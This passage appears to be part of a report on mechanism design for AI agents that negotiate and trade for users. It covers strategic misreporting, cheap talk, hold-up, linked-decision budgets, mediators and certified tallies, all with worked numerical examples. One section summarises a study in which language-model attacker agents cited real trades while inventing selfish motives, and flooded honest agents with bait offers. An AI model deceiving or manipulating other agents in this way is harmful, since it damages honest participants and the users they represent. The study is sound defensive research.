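Products also have several features, and shopping agents may have to compete for scarce products. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (Aldridge, September 2026) proposes a rule for allocating them. Each agent reports how much its user cares about features such as battery life and sound quality. The rule finds the single combination of features that best summarizes the products, then uses it to give every product and every agent one score. The highest-scoring agent gets the highest-scoring product, and so on down the list. The rule is fast even in very large markets, but it discards part of what agents report.

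Aldridge gives an example of a profitable lie. Two products have feature ratings of (8, 0.7) and (4, 5). The first agent's user puts nearly equal weight on the two features and values the products at 6.04 and 6.38. If the agent reports honestly, its score of 0.909 is higher than its rival's 0.804, so it gets the first product, which its user likes less. If it exaggerates the importance of the second feature, its score falls to 0.784 and it gets the second product, so its user gains 0.34. The rival is left with the first product. Its user values the products at about 4.83 and 6.36 on the same scale, and so loses 1.53, much more than the first user gains.

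A larger simulation had ten shopping agents competing for ten pairs of headphones with six features. One agent, representing a student on a budget, did worse by being honest than it would have on average under random assignment. A search through 200,000 possible false reports found one that raised the student's value by 33.6, to well above the random average. The search kept the other nine agents' reports fixed. Elsewhere, Aldridge advises operators who use the rule not to assume that agents are honest, and either to add incentives for honesty or to tell users about the problem.

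*Random serial dictatorship* is a much simpler rule that is strategy-proof and did about as well. Agents take turns in random order, and each picks its favorite from the products that are left. An agent picks only once and can't affect what is left when its turn comes, so it has no reason to pick anything but its user's favorite. In 100 simulated markets, 15 per cent of agents did worse than the random average under this rule, compared with 16 per cent under Aldridge's. Those figures assume honest reports under both rules, which is a safer assumption for the serial dictatorship. Hoshino and colleagues found that language-model agents were almost perfectly truthful under it.

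Taking turns works here because each agent gets only one product. If the two firms in the main example took turns and could each take only one issue, each would get 60 points. If the first firm could take as much as it wanted, it would take both issues.

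## Negotiations whose possible terms cannot be listed in advance

A mechanism needs a list of possible outcomes before anyone can report what each one is worth. An open-ended negotiation has no such list because the parties can invent new terms as they talk. Suppose a road-sensor company is licensing its traffic data to a delivery firm, and the two firms' agents negotiate the contract in free text. The license is worth $100,000 to the delivery firm and costs the sensor company $60,000 to supply.

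### Ideas that agents keep to themselves

During the talks, the delivery firm's agent realizes that the firm's vans could report broken sensors. The reports would be worth 30 to the sensor company and cost the delivery firm 10, so adding them to the contract would raise the total gains from 40 to 60. If the agents evenly split the gains they both know about, the delivery firm earns 30 by mentioning the reports before the license is settled. But its agent could first settle the license at a price of 80, which gives each side 20, and then offer the reports separately at a take-it-or-leave-it price of 29. The delivery firm would then earn 39 in total and the sensor company 21.

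The agent hasn't lied about any term under discussion, so a rule that makes honest reports a dominant strategy wouldn't have stopped it from withholding ideas. Withholding ideas also wastes some of them. If the talks end with the license, both firms lose their share of the extra 20.

A fixed price can make an agent less likely to propose new terms. Suppose an operator sets the price of the license at 80, and the sensor company's agent thinks of an exit clause that would be worth 25 to the delivery firm and cost its own user 10. The agent can't charge for the clause, so it has no reason to propose it.

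VCG gives each side the whole gain from the deal, so it would reward new ideas in full. An agent that adds the van reports would raise its user's profit from 40 to 60, and the operator's subsidy would also rise by 20. But the two agents could also invent a worthless clause and both claim it is valuable, and the operator would have no past trades to check their figures against.

Even measuring how well such a negotiation went is difficult. Albayaydh and Zhao define efficiency as the total value of the outcome reached divided by that of the best possible outcome. They can calculate this for their test cases because the best outcome is known, but it isn't known for a contract whose terms the agents are still inventing.

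### A billion packages

Suppose the operator limits the list to 30 yes-or-no terms, such as audit rights, exclusivity and the van reports. These terms can form $2^{30}$ packages, or about 1.07 billion. Under VCG, each agent would have to report a value for each package.

Agents cannot, in general, avoid this problem by skipping packages that are obviously bad. In *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, Nisan and Segal (2006) proved that any procedure that always finds the best outcome must also reveal prices at which each side would choose that outcome for itself, which proves that it is the best. If the terms can interact in arbitrary ways, two parties need at least as many numbers as it would take to describe one party's preferences completely. With 30 terms, that is over a billion numbers, even if both agents are honest.

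The hardest cases occur when the buyer's value for each package exceeds the seller's cost by the same amount, making all the packages equally good. If the buyer's value for just one package rises by a dollar, that package becomes the best, and a buyer and seller who never discussed it would miss it.

Nisan and Segal also considered two bidders who want different combinations of 40 items. To guarantee a better result than selling all the items together, the bidders might have to exchange about 16 gigabytes of data, which would take 164 years to type. Software could send it in a little over two minutes on a gigabit connection, but the amount of data grows exponentially with the number of items. In a negotiation over 60 contract terms, sending one eight-byte number for each possible package of terms would take more than 2,000 years on the same connection, and an agent would still have to work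 out what each package was worth to its user.

The numbers are manageable when terms interact less. Thirty figures are enough if no term's value depends on the others, and 465 are enough if terms interact only in pairs. But contract terms often depend on each other in larger groups. For example, audit rights are worth more with a penalty for errors, and the penalty is worth more if the delivery firm can't easily leave. Nisan and Segal found that exponential growth can still occur even when each extra item adds less value than the one before.

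Stopping early would also weaken the incentive to be honest, because an agent's best choice would then depend on what it believes about the other side. Shortcuts weaken this incentive in VCG auctions too.

### What only the seller knows

So far, the delivery firm has known what the license is worth to it. Now suppose the data is worth 100 to the firm if it is accurate and 10 if it isn't, and only the sensor company knows which. Economists call such values *interdependent* because one side's value depends on what the other side knows. A strategy-proof rule gives the delivery firm's agent no reason to lie about its user's value, but here the agent doesn't know that value.

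Suppose four datasets in five are accurate, supplying one costs 60 either way, and the price is 70. The delivery firm gains 12 on average by buying, but it loses 60 whenever the data is inaccurate. The right choice for its agent depends on a fact that the sensor company's agent knows. The operator can't learn that fact by asking, because the sensor company earns 10 from a sale in either case, so its agent will always claim that the data is accurate. Under a rule that relies on such claims, the company in effect sells either every time, for an average total gain of 22, or never. Selling only the accurate data would raise the average to 32.

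The problem remains when accuracy also matters to the seller, for example because it can sell accurate data to other customers. *The Limits of ex post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) considers a weaker standard than strategy-proofness, under which honesty must be best for each party whatever the others know, as long as the others are honest too. It assumes that each party knows several separate facts, that these facts affect the other parties' values, and that the parties can pay each other. For almost every way in which values could depend on the facts, the only rules without randomness that meet this standard choose the same outcome whatever anyone reports.

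Suppose a rule chooses between a live data feed and daily files. Wherever a small change in the facts would switch its choice, each side must be indifferent between the two at the prices it faces, or one side could gain by lying slightly. But the two firms usually weigh the facts differently. A rise in accuracy might matter as much to the sensor company as a small cut in its running costs, while the delivery firm cares a lot about accuracy and hardly at all about those costs. Jehiel and colleagues proved that keeping both sides honest requires certain of these trade-offs to match, which happens only by coincidence.

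This result does not apply to some auctions. Bikhchandani (2006), in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods*, points out that the result requires at least two parties to care about the choice between any two outcomes. When two buyers compete for one item, the first doesn't care whether the second gets it or nobody does. Bikhchandani constructed a rule for such sales under which honesty is still best by this standard, although the item goes unsold when the two highest values are close. In the data contract, both firms care about almost every term, so this exception offers little help.

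Requiring honesty to be best only on average still doesn't restore full efficiency. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, found that when each party knows several relevant facts, a rule that always picks the best outcome generally can't meet even this weaker standard. Such a rule can exist if each party's information reduces to a single number.

The agents may solve the problem in practice by inventing a term. If the contract lets the delivery firm audit the data and get a refund when the data is inaccurate, a sensor company with bad data would lose its 60 in costs, so it won't offer the license. Only accurate data is then licensed, and the average gain reaches 32. This works because the payment depends on a test of the data instead of a claim about it. The test must be reliable, which may be possible for sensor readings but is harder to achieve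 for a promise such as "reasonable support".

### Talk before the price

The agents could negotiate the terms in free text and leave only the price to a formal rule. Suppose they choose the halfway rule, and both know the license is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 60. If both expect a price of 90, the buyer's agent does best to bid 90 and the seller's agent to ask 90. A price of 70 would be just as stable. A message such as "we can't sign below 90" can therefore determine the price, even if it is untrue and doesn't bind anyone.

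Economists call free, non-binding and unverifiable statements *cheap talk*. *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) and *Pre-play communication in two-person sealed-bid double auctions* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1989) examine its effects when traders don't know what the goods are worth to each other. According to *Pre-auction strategic communication* (Yan, 2026), both found that talking beforehand can create equilibria that the formal game alone doesn't have. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, a trader that sounds reluctant may get a better price but risks ending the talks.

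Banning talk would make some deals harder to find. *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* reports that people who could talk before a halfway-rule auction did better than any equilibrium without talk allows, especially when they talked face to face. They often agreed on a single price, which both then submitted. Saran (2012), in *How Naiveté improves efficiency in trading with preplay communication*, found that if some traders are always honest, the strategic ones misreport less. Language models that are honest out of habit might have the same effect, as long as they stay in the market.

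If the operator fixes the price without regard to the conversation, talk has nothing to influence. Letting the seller set the price afterwards can also be harmless when there is only one good. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026) proved in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* that talk can't benefit either side in that case, because every buyer would send whichever message brought the lowest price and the seller would learn nothing from it. But they found that talk can matter when there are several goods, when the seller knows something that affects the buyer's value, or when the same parties trade repeatedly. All three conditions may hold for a data contract.

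Sometimes the talk helps both sides. In one of their examples, a dealer has a single car, either red or blue, that cost $30. Half of the buyers would pay $40 for their favorite color and nothing for the other. The rest would pay $48 for their favorite and $46 for the other. Without talk, the dealer charges $46 and earns $8 on average, while buyers gain $0.50 on average. If buyers name their favorite color before learning which car the dealer has, the dealer charges $40 when the car matches and $46 when it doesn't. Average profit rises to $9 and buyers' average gain to $2. Buyers gain nothing by lying, because they don't know which answer will bring the lower price.

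In another example, a seller of two goods asks the buyer which one they value more, then posts a menu of prices. Asking first raises the seller's expected profit from $335 to $339 and cuts the buyer's expected gain from $15 to $11. Refusing to answer doesn't protect the buyer, because the seller can announce that it will treat silence as a preference for the first good.

Talk can also determine whether a strategy-proof sale happens. Suppose the sensor company can either hold a second-price auction for an exclusive license or sell to a known buyer. In Yan's model of this choice, bidders reveal only whether their values are above a threshold, and the seller holds the auction only if all of them report that they are. A bidder that revealed more would face a higher reserve price than its rivals. With two bidders, the seller does better by committing in advance to the same reserve price for both.

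*Efficient Trading Mechanisms with Pre-play Communication* (1991) describes a class of simple mechanisms that traders can't affect by talking beforehand, but its results require each trader's value to be independent of what the others know.

The operator could close the text channel, but then the delivery firm's agent couldn't propose the van reports. It could also restrict the format of messages and check each one against the protocol, as Albayaydh and Zhao did, but a false claim about a red line would probably still pass the check.

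### After the contract is signed

A contract can't provide for every future event. Suppose that a year later, the delivery firm can spend 20 on routing software that works only with this supplier's data and would add 50 to the value of the license. The contract doesn't mention such software, so the firms will have to agree on a new price at renewal. If they split the extra 50 evenly, the delivery firm gets 25, which leaves a profit of 5 after the cost of the software.

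A supplier's stubborn agent could hold out for 40 of the 50. The delivery firm would give in, because it has already spent the 20 and would otherwise get nothing from the software. It would then lose 10 overall. A delivery firm that expects this problem, known as *hold-up*, won't buy the software, and the two firms will miss out on a net gain of 30.

Visible stubbornness can therefore hurt the supplier. A flexible supplier earns 25 from each customer that buys the software. A stubborn one earns 40 from each customer that didn't foresee its demand and nothing from those that did, so stubbornness earns more only if over 62.5 per cent of customers fail to foresee it. Once customers have bought the software, the supplier has more to gain from a reputation for never giving in. A supplier with many existing customers and few new prospects may therefore profit from a reputation that would ruin a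 newcomer.

Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed a theory of ownership around this problem. In their theory, a firm that owns an asset has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. For instance, if the delivery firm keeps a permanent copy of the data, the supplier's threat to cut off access at renewal is weaker.

Economists disagree about how serious the gaps in contracts are. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that parties don't need to describe future events if they can foresee how their payoffs might vary. They could agree now on a mechanism and report the details once they know them. The two firms, for example, could agree today on a rule for pricing any future improvement. But they may later want to renegotiate that rule. Ilya Segal, and separately Hart and Moore, showed that when the future is complex enough and the parties can't prevent renegotiation,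 even the best contract may achieve little more than no contract.

### What language models can elicit

Language models might make the reporting problem much easier, because they can learn what users want from ordinary conversation. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) tested this in auctions for packages of items. Each person has a software *proxy* that submits bids. The operator uses the bids to find an allocation and prices, then asks each proxy whether its person is satisfied. Proxies for dissatisfied people ask them more questions and revise their bids, and the process repeats until everyone is satisfied.

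A conventional proxy asks only what a given package is worth or which package the person prefers at given prices. Some of the language-model proxies also estimate the values of packages they haven't asked about, and one starts with an open question about what the person wants. The best design came close to the most efficient allocation while asking up to five times fewer questions than the conventional proxy.

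Language models played the people in this test, answering from short written descriptions. Real managers may be less consistent, or may not know what an exit clause is worth to their firm. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) also reports better allocations with less mental effort for participants, and says that careful testing is essential before a real course-assignment system adopts the method.

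Even before language models, there were ways to ask bidders fewer questions. Hudson and Sandholm (2002), in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, found that an auctioneer who chooses questions well needs a shrinking fraction of bidders' full valuations as the number of items grows. But the full valuations grow exponentially with the number of items, so even a shrinking fraction of them can be large. If the number of questions grew by half with each new term, a negotiation over 30 terms would require about 190,000 questions.

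Language models have also learned what contracts usually look like, so they don't have to ask about every combination of terms. For example, audit rights tend to go with penalties. Nisan and Segal's bound applies to procedures that must always find the best package. They also proved that the average burden can be exponential for certain distributions of values, but didn't claim that those distributions are realistic. For ordinary contracts, a well-informed agent may therefore find a very good package quickly, though it isn't guaranteed to find the best one. Better interviews would also help with the problem in Project Swap, where agents had too little information about their users.

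The method still needs to scale to negotiations with many terms. Some of Huang and colleagues' proxies use a language model to estimate a value for every package they haven't asked about. With 30 yes-or-no terms, that would mean about a billion estimates.

Better elicitation also doesn't give agents a reason to pass on what they learn. The auction in Huang and colleagues' test charges people the full value their proxies report for the packages they win, so a person gains by having the proxy report less. The proxies that estimate values already reduce their estimates by 25 per cent to avoid overpaying, so they bid 7.50 for a package they estimate at 10. Huang and colleagues assumed truthful reporting, and noted that real auctions often use formats that aren't strategy-proof.

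An agent that understands its user perfectly may also choose to be vague. *Strategic Inaccuracy in Bargaining* (Hidir, 2017) models a buyer who describes its taste before the seller makes a final offer. A more exact description brings a better-fitting offer but also a higher price, so the buyer does best to reveal only enough to get a deal. If the delivery firm's agent says it needs only rush-hour data from city centers, the sensor company can tailor the license and charge nearly all that the license is worth to the firm. A better interview with the delivery firm's managers wouldn't change that incentive, just as a better interview with the sensor company's managers wouldn't make their claims about accuracy more believable.

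Language models may do more to discourage agents from withholding ideas. In the van example, the delivery firm gets 30 if its agent mentions the reports at the start. If the agent waits until the license is settled, the firm gets 39 if its agent proposes the reports first, but only 21 if the sensor company's agent has the same idea and makes its own final offer first. Waiting therefore pays only if the sensor company's agent has less than an even chance of being first. Agents that run on the same model will probably think of many of the same standard clauses, which makes waiting riskier. They are less likely to both think of ideas that depend on private knowledge, such as which broken sensors the vans pass every morning.

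## Partial remedies for multi-issue bargaining

Strategy-proof rules handle long contracts badly, but weaker arrangements can take away some of the profit from exaggerating or refusing to concede.

### A budget for strong claims

Suppose two firms disagree about 100 clauses of a contract. Winning a clause is worth 1 or 2 points to each firm, with equal odds and independently of everything else. A mediator asks each firm's agent which clauses are worth 2. If only one agent marks a clause, its firm wins that clause; otherwise a coin toss decides.

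Two honest agents average 87.5 points each. An agent that marks every clause as important averages 112.5 against an honest one, which averages 50. If both mark everything, the marks carry no information and each agent averages 75. Exaggerating scores higher whatever the other agent does, so selection would eventually leave only exaggerators.

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) proposed giving each agent a budget of claims. Here, each agent would have to mark exactly 50 clauses as important, because about half should be. An agent that marks a minor clause then has to leave an important one unmarked. A mark raises the chance of winning a clause from 25 to 75 per cent, so on average the agent gains 0.5 points on the minor clause and loses 1 on the important one.

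An agent that is as honest as its budget allows averages about 86.5 points, and the other agent can't push it below that without knowing which clauses matter to it. The missing point comes from cases where the number of important clauses happens not to fit the budget. If a firm has 54 important clauses, for instance, its agent has to deny that four of them matter. On average, the budget forces about four false statements per 100 clauses.

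Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that these losses vanish as the number of linked decisions grows. With $K$ decisions, the share of forced lies shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{K}$, from 4 per cent for 100 clauses to 0.4 per cent for 10,000. In every equilibrium, each side's average payoff approaches what it would get if everyone were honest, and groups that lie together gain almost nothing. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) later loosened one of the bounds, but the theorem still holds.

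The method also works for prices. If a buyer and a seller trade many separate items, and each must report every possible value as often as it is expected to occur, the loss that Myerson and Satterthwaite found for a single item approaches zero as the number of items grows. *A note on linked bargaining* describes a refinement that makes this loss shrink exponentially.

The theorem relies on several conditions:

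- Each side's values are independent across decisions and of the other side's values, and they add up.
- The mediator knows how often each value should occur.
- No other rule would raise one side's average payoff without lowering the other's.
- If the decisions come one after another, both sides are patient.

Contract clauses often break the first condition. For example, audit rights are worth more alongside a penalty. The second condition fails if 70 clauses really matter to one firm. An agent that can propose new clauses could also pad the list with 100 that its user doesn't care about, gaining 50 more marks to use on clauses the user does care about.

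The budget also doesn't stop an agent from refusing to take part. Jackson and Sonnenschein let participants reject all the results together at the end, which protects anyone with an unlucky run of values. But suppose one agent visibly can't sign unless it gets 70 marks and the other agent gets 50. Ignoring chance differences, the stubborn agent's user would get 97.5 points and the other user would get 72.5. The other agent would still accept if having no contract is worth nothing.

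### One price for the whole package

A mediator that knows how often each value occurs may be hard to find. *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing, 2016) models two sides that bargain without a mediator but know how much there is to gain in total.

In their example, a seller has four rugs. The seller values two of them at 0 and two at 8, and the buyer values two at 10 and two at 2. Each pairing of a seller value with a buyer value occurs once, but neither side knows how the other values any particular rug. Three of the rugs should change hands because the buyer values them more than the seller does, for a total gain of 14.

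If the two bargain over each rug separately, every equilibrium wastes some of this. The seller prices the rugs worth 0 above 2, hoping the buyer values them at 10, and sells the remaining one later at a lower price, after a delay that hurts both.

If the buyer and seller can make offers for any combination of rugs, the seller can ask 15 for the two rugs worth 0 plus either of the others. The buyer picks the combination worth 22, and each side gains 7. Hiding which rugs they value would only shrink the total gain they are dividing. Jackson and colleagues proved that every equilibrium of this kind of bargaining is efficient when the total gain is known.

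Package offers remove the reward for lying about individual rugs, but the buyer and seller still have to agree on one price. A seller that visibly can't go below 20 would keep 12 and leave the buyer 2, as in the opening haggle. The proof covers agents that take turns making offers and lose by waiting, but it doesn't cover agents that have committed themselves beforehand.

Experiments support the case for packages. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler found that laboratory subjects often traded the right set of issues without knowing how the other side valued each one, but only if they could make package deals. More information raised agreement rates when there was little to gain overall, though it could also backfire. In *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals*, Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues (2025) added experiments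 and extended the theory to cases where the total is unknown or only roughly known.

### A mediator with a single draft

Pricing every package is impossible for a contract with 100 clauses. A mediator can instead keep one draft and ask the agents to vote on small changes to it. Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003), in *Negotiating Complex Contracts*, simulated this with 100 yes-or-no clauses, which allow about $10^{30}$ contracts. Each pair of clauses had a random value to each agent. The mediator changed one clause at a time and kept the change if both agents accepted.

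Some agents accepted only improvements. Others accepted a loss of $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ started high and fell during the negotiation. An agent would accept a loss of 1 about 61 per cent of the time when $T$ was 2, but only 14 per cent when $T$ was 0.5. Accepting early losses can help because a contract that is worse for now may lead to a much better one.

In the first row of the table below, "cooperating" means accepting some losses and "exploiting" means accepting only improvements. In the other two rows, "cooperating" means voting honestly and "exploiting" means exaggerating. Each score is an agent's result as a share of the best result it could have had.

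| Mediator's rule | Both cooperate | One exploits (exploiter / other) | Both exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only changes that both accept | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.99 / 0.51 | 0.73 / 0.74 |
| Sometimes pursue rejected drafts | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.93 / 0.66 | 0.81 / 0.81 |
| The same, with balanced wins | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.78 / 0.81 | 0.79 / 0.79 |

Under the first rule, agents that never concede move the others toward contracts that suit only themselves. A stubborn agent also does better against another stubborn agent than a conceding agent does, so selection would favor stubborn agents whatever the starting mix. But in the opening haggle, two stubborn agents got nothing, so some flexible agents could persist.

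Klein and colleagues first tried agents that start out conceding and stop if their opponent doesn't. These agents needed several hundred proposals to recognize an opponent's type, but the first 100 had already settled 40 to 60 per cent of the final total value. Agents that started out less willing to concede avoided being exploited, but their contracts were hardly better than those of agents that never conceded.

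Under the second rule, the mediator makes the concessions by sometimes continuing from a draft that an agent has rejected, so agents can safely vote for what they prefer. They also mark each vote as strong or weak, and a strong yes outweighs a weak no. With honest votes, the contracts reached about 99 per cent of the highest possible total value. But an agent that called all its votes strong gained at the other's expense, and exaggerating was again the better choice whether the other agent was honest or exaggerated too.

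A cap on strong votes, similar to Jackson and Sonnenschein's budget, didn't solve this. A low cap discarded useful information, while a higher one let an exaggerator save its strong votes for the end and pull the draft its way. The mediator solved the problem by counting how often each agent had won over the other's objection and never letting the two counts differ by more than three. Exaggerators used up their wins on small gains, while honest agents mostly won the changes that mattered to them. Agents then did better by being honest than by exaggerating, against both honest and exaggerating opponents.

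Klein and colleagues tested only a few programmed strategies (constant, random and late exaggeration), so their result doesn't prove that honesty is dominant. An agent trained against the mediator might find a more effective way to manipulate it. The values in their tests depended only on pairs of clauses, and contracts with more complex dependencies are harder to search. The agents also couldn't refuse to sign the final draft. If they could, a user whose agent visibly can't accept a score below 0.95 could still try to force better terms at that point.

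The votes also give the mediator a lot of information. Negotiations took about 800 proposals to settle when losses were accepted, and about 100 when they weren't. *Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains* (2016) notes that later methods of this kind also need a mediator that both sides trust, which isn't always available.

### Mediating the choice of agent

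Users choose how tough their agents are before a mediator meets those agents. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz propose intervening in that choice. In their example, two users each pick a strong or a cheap model, and the second can add a market-price tool that improves its bargaining position. Both pick cheap models and the second adds the tool, so each earns 3.90. With strong models and no tool, the first would earn 3.91 and the second 4.23.

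If the platform bans the tool, the result changes to 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second user ends up slightly worse off. Madmon and Tennenholtz warn that bans on legitimate tools can stifle innovation or lead users to evade the rules.

A conditional payment can work without a ban. In the opening haggle, a fee of 4 for using a stubborn agent would cut that agent's profit against a flexible one from 8 to 4, below the 5 that a flexible agent would earn. Against a stubborn opponent, a stubborn agent would lose 4, while a flexible agent would earn 2 by conceding. Everyone would choose flexible agents, and nobody would pay the fee. But the operator has to recognize stubborn agents, and a user can make an honest agent stubborn by giving it a false cost.

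Advice from a mediator is a weaker remedy than either of these. Suppose two users must choose the same message format, either free text or a fixed structure. If both use free text, the first earns 5 and the second earns 3. If both use structure, the first earns 3 and the second earns 5. If they choose differently, each loses 2. A mediator can toss a coin and tell both which format to use. Each then earns 4 on average, and neither gains by ignoring the advice if the other follows it. But if the first user has visibly deployed an agent that handles only free text, the second does best to use free text too, however the coin lands.

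### Mediated trade between language models

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested a mediator that carries out trades. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. A unit cost 1 to make and was worth 3 to an agent that needed it. An agent could cheat by taking a partner's goods and delivering nothing, unless both had handed the trade to the mediator. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added 16 agents that always cheated.

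Honest agents' average total profit was 1,556 with the mediator, 1,209 with only free communication and 1,130 with a system of penalty contracts. Agents rejected many of the contracts or let them expire, and broke 21 per cent of those that came due. They completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the market without contracts.

Ng and Shen then wrote six sets of instructions for attackers that also ran on the language model. The most damaging attackers cited real trades but invented selfish motives for them, and flooded honest agents with bait offers. They cut honest agents' profit by 13.3 per cent, to 1,350, but the market kept working.

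However, each figure comes from a single run. The first version of the attack raised honest agents' profit by 14 per cent, so chance may account for much of these differences. All the attack runs used the mediator, so they don't show how much worse the same attack would have been without it.

The mediator prevents broken promises, including some refusals to deliver after a deal, but it does little about hard bargaining. If an agent demands four units for one, its partner accepts, and both hand the trade over to the mediator, the standard option is to carry it out on the proposer's terms.

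Agents may be able to write such protections themselves. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, the British research agency ARIA describes a project it funded. Samuele Marro's team had pairs of language-model agents negotiate contracts and turn them into *smart contracts*, blockchain programs that carry out an agreement automatically. Marro hopes to extend this from two agents to 1,000 and from contracts to whole systems of cooperation.

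Automatic enforcement works only for terms that a program can check, such as a payment after delivery. It also doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains. A seller could use a smart contract to forfeit a deposit if it ever accepts less than 8, which would make its demand more believable. Ng and Shen cite a 2026 proof by Marro and co-authors that when contracts have gaps, no mechanism can bring self-interested agents all the way to the best joint result. Agents that also care about the group's welfare can reach it.

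### When a mediator can't get the truth

Some mediators can only collect reports and give advice, without charging money or enforcing anything. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) works out when participants will tell such a mediator the truth. Its main application is to competing firms that set their own prices.

If each firm's cost is private, no mediator can get honest reports that affect the outcome, however the costs are distributed. Each firm wants its rivals to charge more, and they will charge more if they expect it to do the same. A low-cost firm would therefore claim a high cost. To keep it honest, the mediator would have to steer rivals toward higher prices after a low-cost report, because a low-cost firm earns more on each customer it gains from them. But rivals wouldn't follow that advice, since they would expect the low-cost firm to charge less,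 and their best response is to charge less too.

A mediator can sometimes get firms to report honestly if their private information is the strength of their demand. A firm that reports weak demand has to accept lower prices from its rivals, but the mediator can compensate it with better information about what they will do. This works only if the weakest possible demand is far enough below the average.

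The firms never do worse with honest mediation than without it. But whenever sharing information could raise their total profit, the need to keep them honest reduces that gain. Customers may welcome the smaller gain, since these firms compete with each other. The model leaves out payments and binding agreements, both of which would give a contract mediator more options.

### Proof that depends on the other side

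If agents can prove what they know, a rule doesn't have to reward them for being honest. But proving one thing can reveal something else that an opponent could exploit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries disputing a territory. One could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover the army's weak point, which the other country could then attack. The country with the strong army may therefore refuse the inspection, and the two fight.

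DiGiovanni and Clifton let each side submit a program that can examine the other's program before revealing anything. The second country's program could disclose everything, but only to a program that is bound to offer an acceptable division and leave the weak point alone. It would disclose nothing to any other program and would punish it. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that any feasible division can then be an equilibrium, as long as it gives each side at least what it could secure under punishment. Because the disclosure can't be false, the division doesn't have to make lying unprofitable, which avoids the loss in the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem.

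In the opening haggle, such programs could prove that the seller's cost is 0 and the buyer's value is 10, then trade at 5. But a price of 8 would also be an equilibrium, and a seller that has visibly committed to a program accepting only 8 can still get that price. Conditional disclosure therefore prevents the misreport but not the stubborn demand. It also assumes a degree of transparency that DiGiovanni and Clifton say current systems lack, and it cannot expose a false figure that a user has given their own agent.

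A trusted mediator could inspect the evidence and pass on only part of it, such as the army's strength but not its weak point. *Mediated Disclosure* (2026) models one informed party and another that acts on the mediator's advice. If the informed party can fully prove its situation, the mediator can bring about any outcome in which the other party is willing to follow the advice. If the informed party withholds the required proof, it gets the outcome it likes least among those the mediator uses.

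### Checking reports against a certified total

A market operator can also detect a lie without knowing who told it. In *Market tallies*, Vaccari (2026) considers a market where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers know how much they value quality. Before anyone reports this information, an independent registry announces one fact about the true totals. If the reports don't match that fact, the operator cancels every trade.

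Suppose three sellers have accurate data and two buyers need it badly. The registry adds the two numbers to get 5 and announces only that the sum is odd. If a seller with bad data claims it is accurate, the reported sum becomes 6, which is even, so nobody trades. Any single false report changes the sum by one and therefore fails the check. If the reports pass, each pair can trade at a price halfway between the buyer's reported value and the seller's reported cost. Under the earlier halfway rule, that price would give traders a reason to lie, but here a trader who lies loses the whole trade.

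With $K$ possible qualities and $L$ types of buyer, the registry needs only $\max\{K, L\}$ different announcements, however many people take part. It numbers the types from 0, adds up everyone's number and announces the remainder after dividing by $\max\{K, L\}$.

The registry needs its own evidence, such as audits or platform records, because a total calculated from the reports would always match them. Sensor data may provide that evidence in some cases, but few registries could know how much a buyer would pay for an exit clause. Two false reports can also cancel out in the total. A seller that wasn't going to trade anyway loses nothing by lying, so it could threaten to wreck everyone else's trades unless they pay it. Vaccari points out that ruling out bad equilibria requires more tools, such as penalties or checks on individuals.

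Running the market also takes more information than checking it. With ten sellers and three qualities, three possible announcements are enough to catch a single lie. But if the operator has only a public announcement to rely on, it needs at least 66 possible announcements to open the right number of places for each quality at posted prices.

### Standard contracts

An operator can avoid most of these difficulties by standardizing most of a contract's terms and auctioning the rest. In the earlier example, a license for traffic data was worth 100 to a delivery firm and cost the sensor company 60 to supply. Suppose a rival can supply equivalent data at a cost of 66. With standard terms, the two suppliers can compete on price alone in a second-price auction. The sensor company wins with the lower bid and is paid the rival's bid of 66. If it insists on 80, it loses the sale. Without a rival, the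 operator would have to post a price instead.

The standard terms leave out an exit clause worth 25 to the delivery firm. The clause would cost the sensor company 10 but the rival only 1. If the suppliers can bid on contracts with and without it, the rival wins with the clause, and the total gain rises from 40 to 58. Under VCG, the rival receives 70 and makes a profit of 3, the amount by which its best offer beats the sensor company's. Both suppliers still do best by bidding honestly, but the delivery firm has to announce what the clause is worth to it and can gain by lying. If it claimed 8 instead of 25, the price would fall from 70 to 68.

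As in other package auctions, the number of bids doubles with each extra term, and the auction can't include terms that nobody has listed. In the earlier example, the van reports would add 20 to the gains from a deal with the sensor company. With the reports and the exit clause, the sensor company's contract would be worth 75, more than the rival's 58. If nobody had listed the reports, the auction would wrongly pick the rival.

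Fixing a term also prevents the two sides from trading it for something else. In the 60/40 example, fixing an even split of both issues gives each firm 50 points instead of 60. *On efficient procedures for multi-issue negotiation* similarly concludes that software agents with deadlines each do best when they negotiate all the issues as one package. The operator should therefore fix the terms that nearly all users want settled the same way, and leave the terms that users weigh differently to be negotiated as a package.

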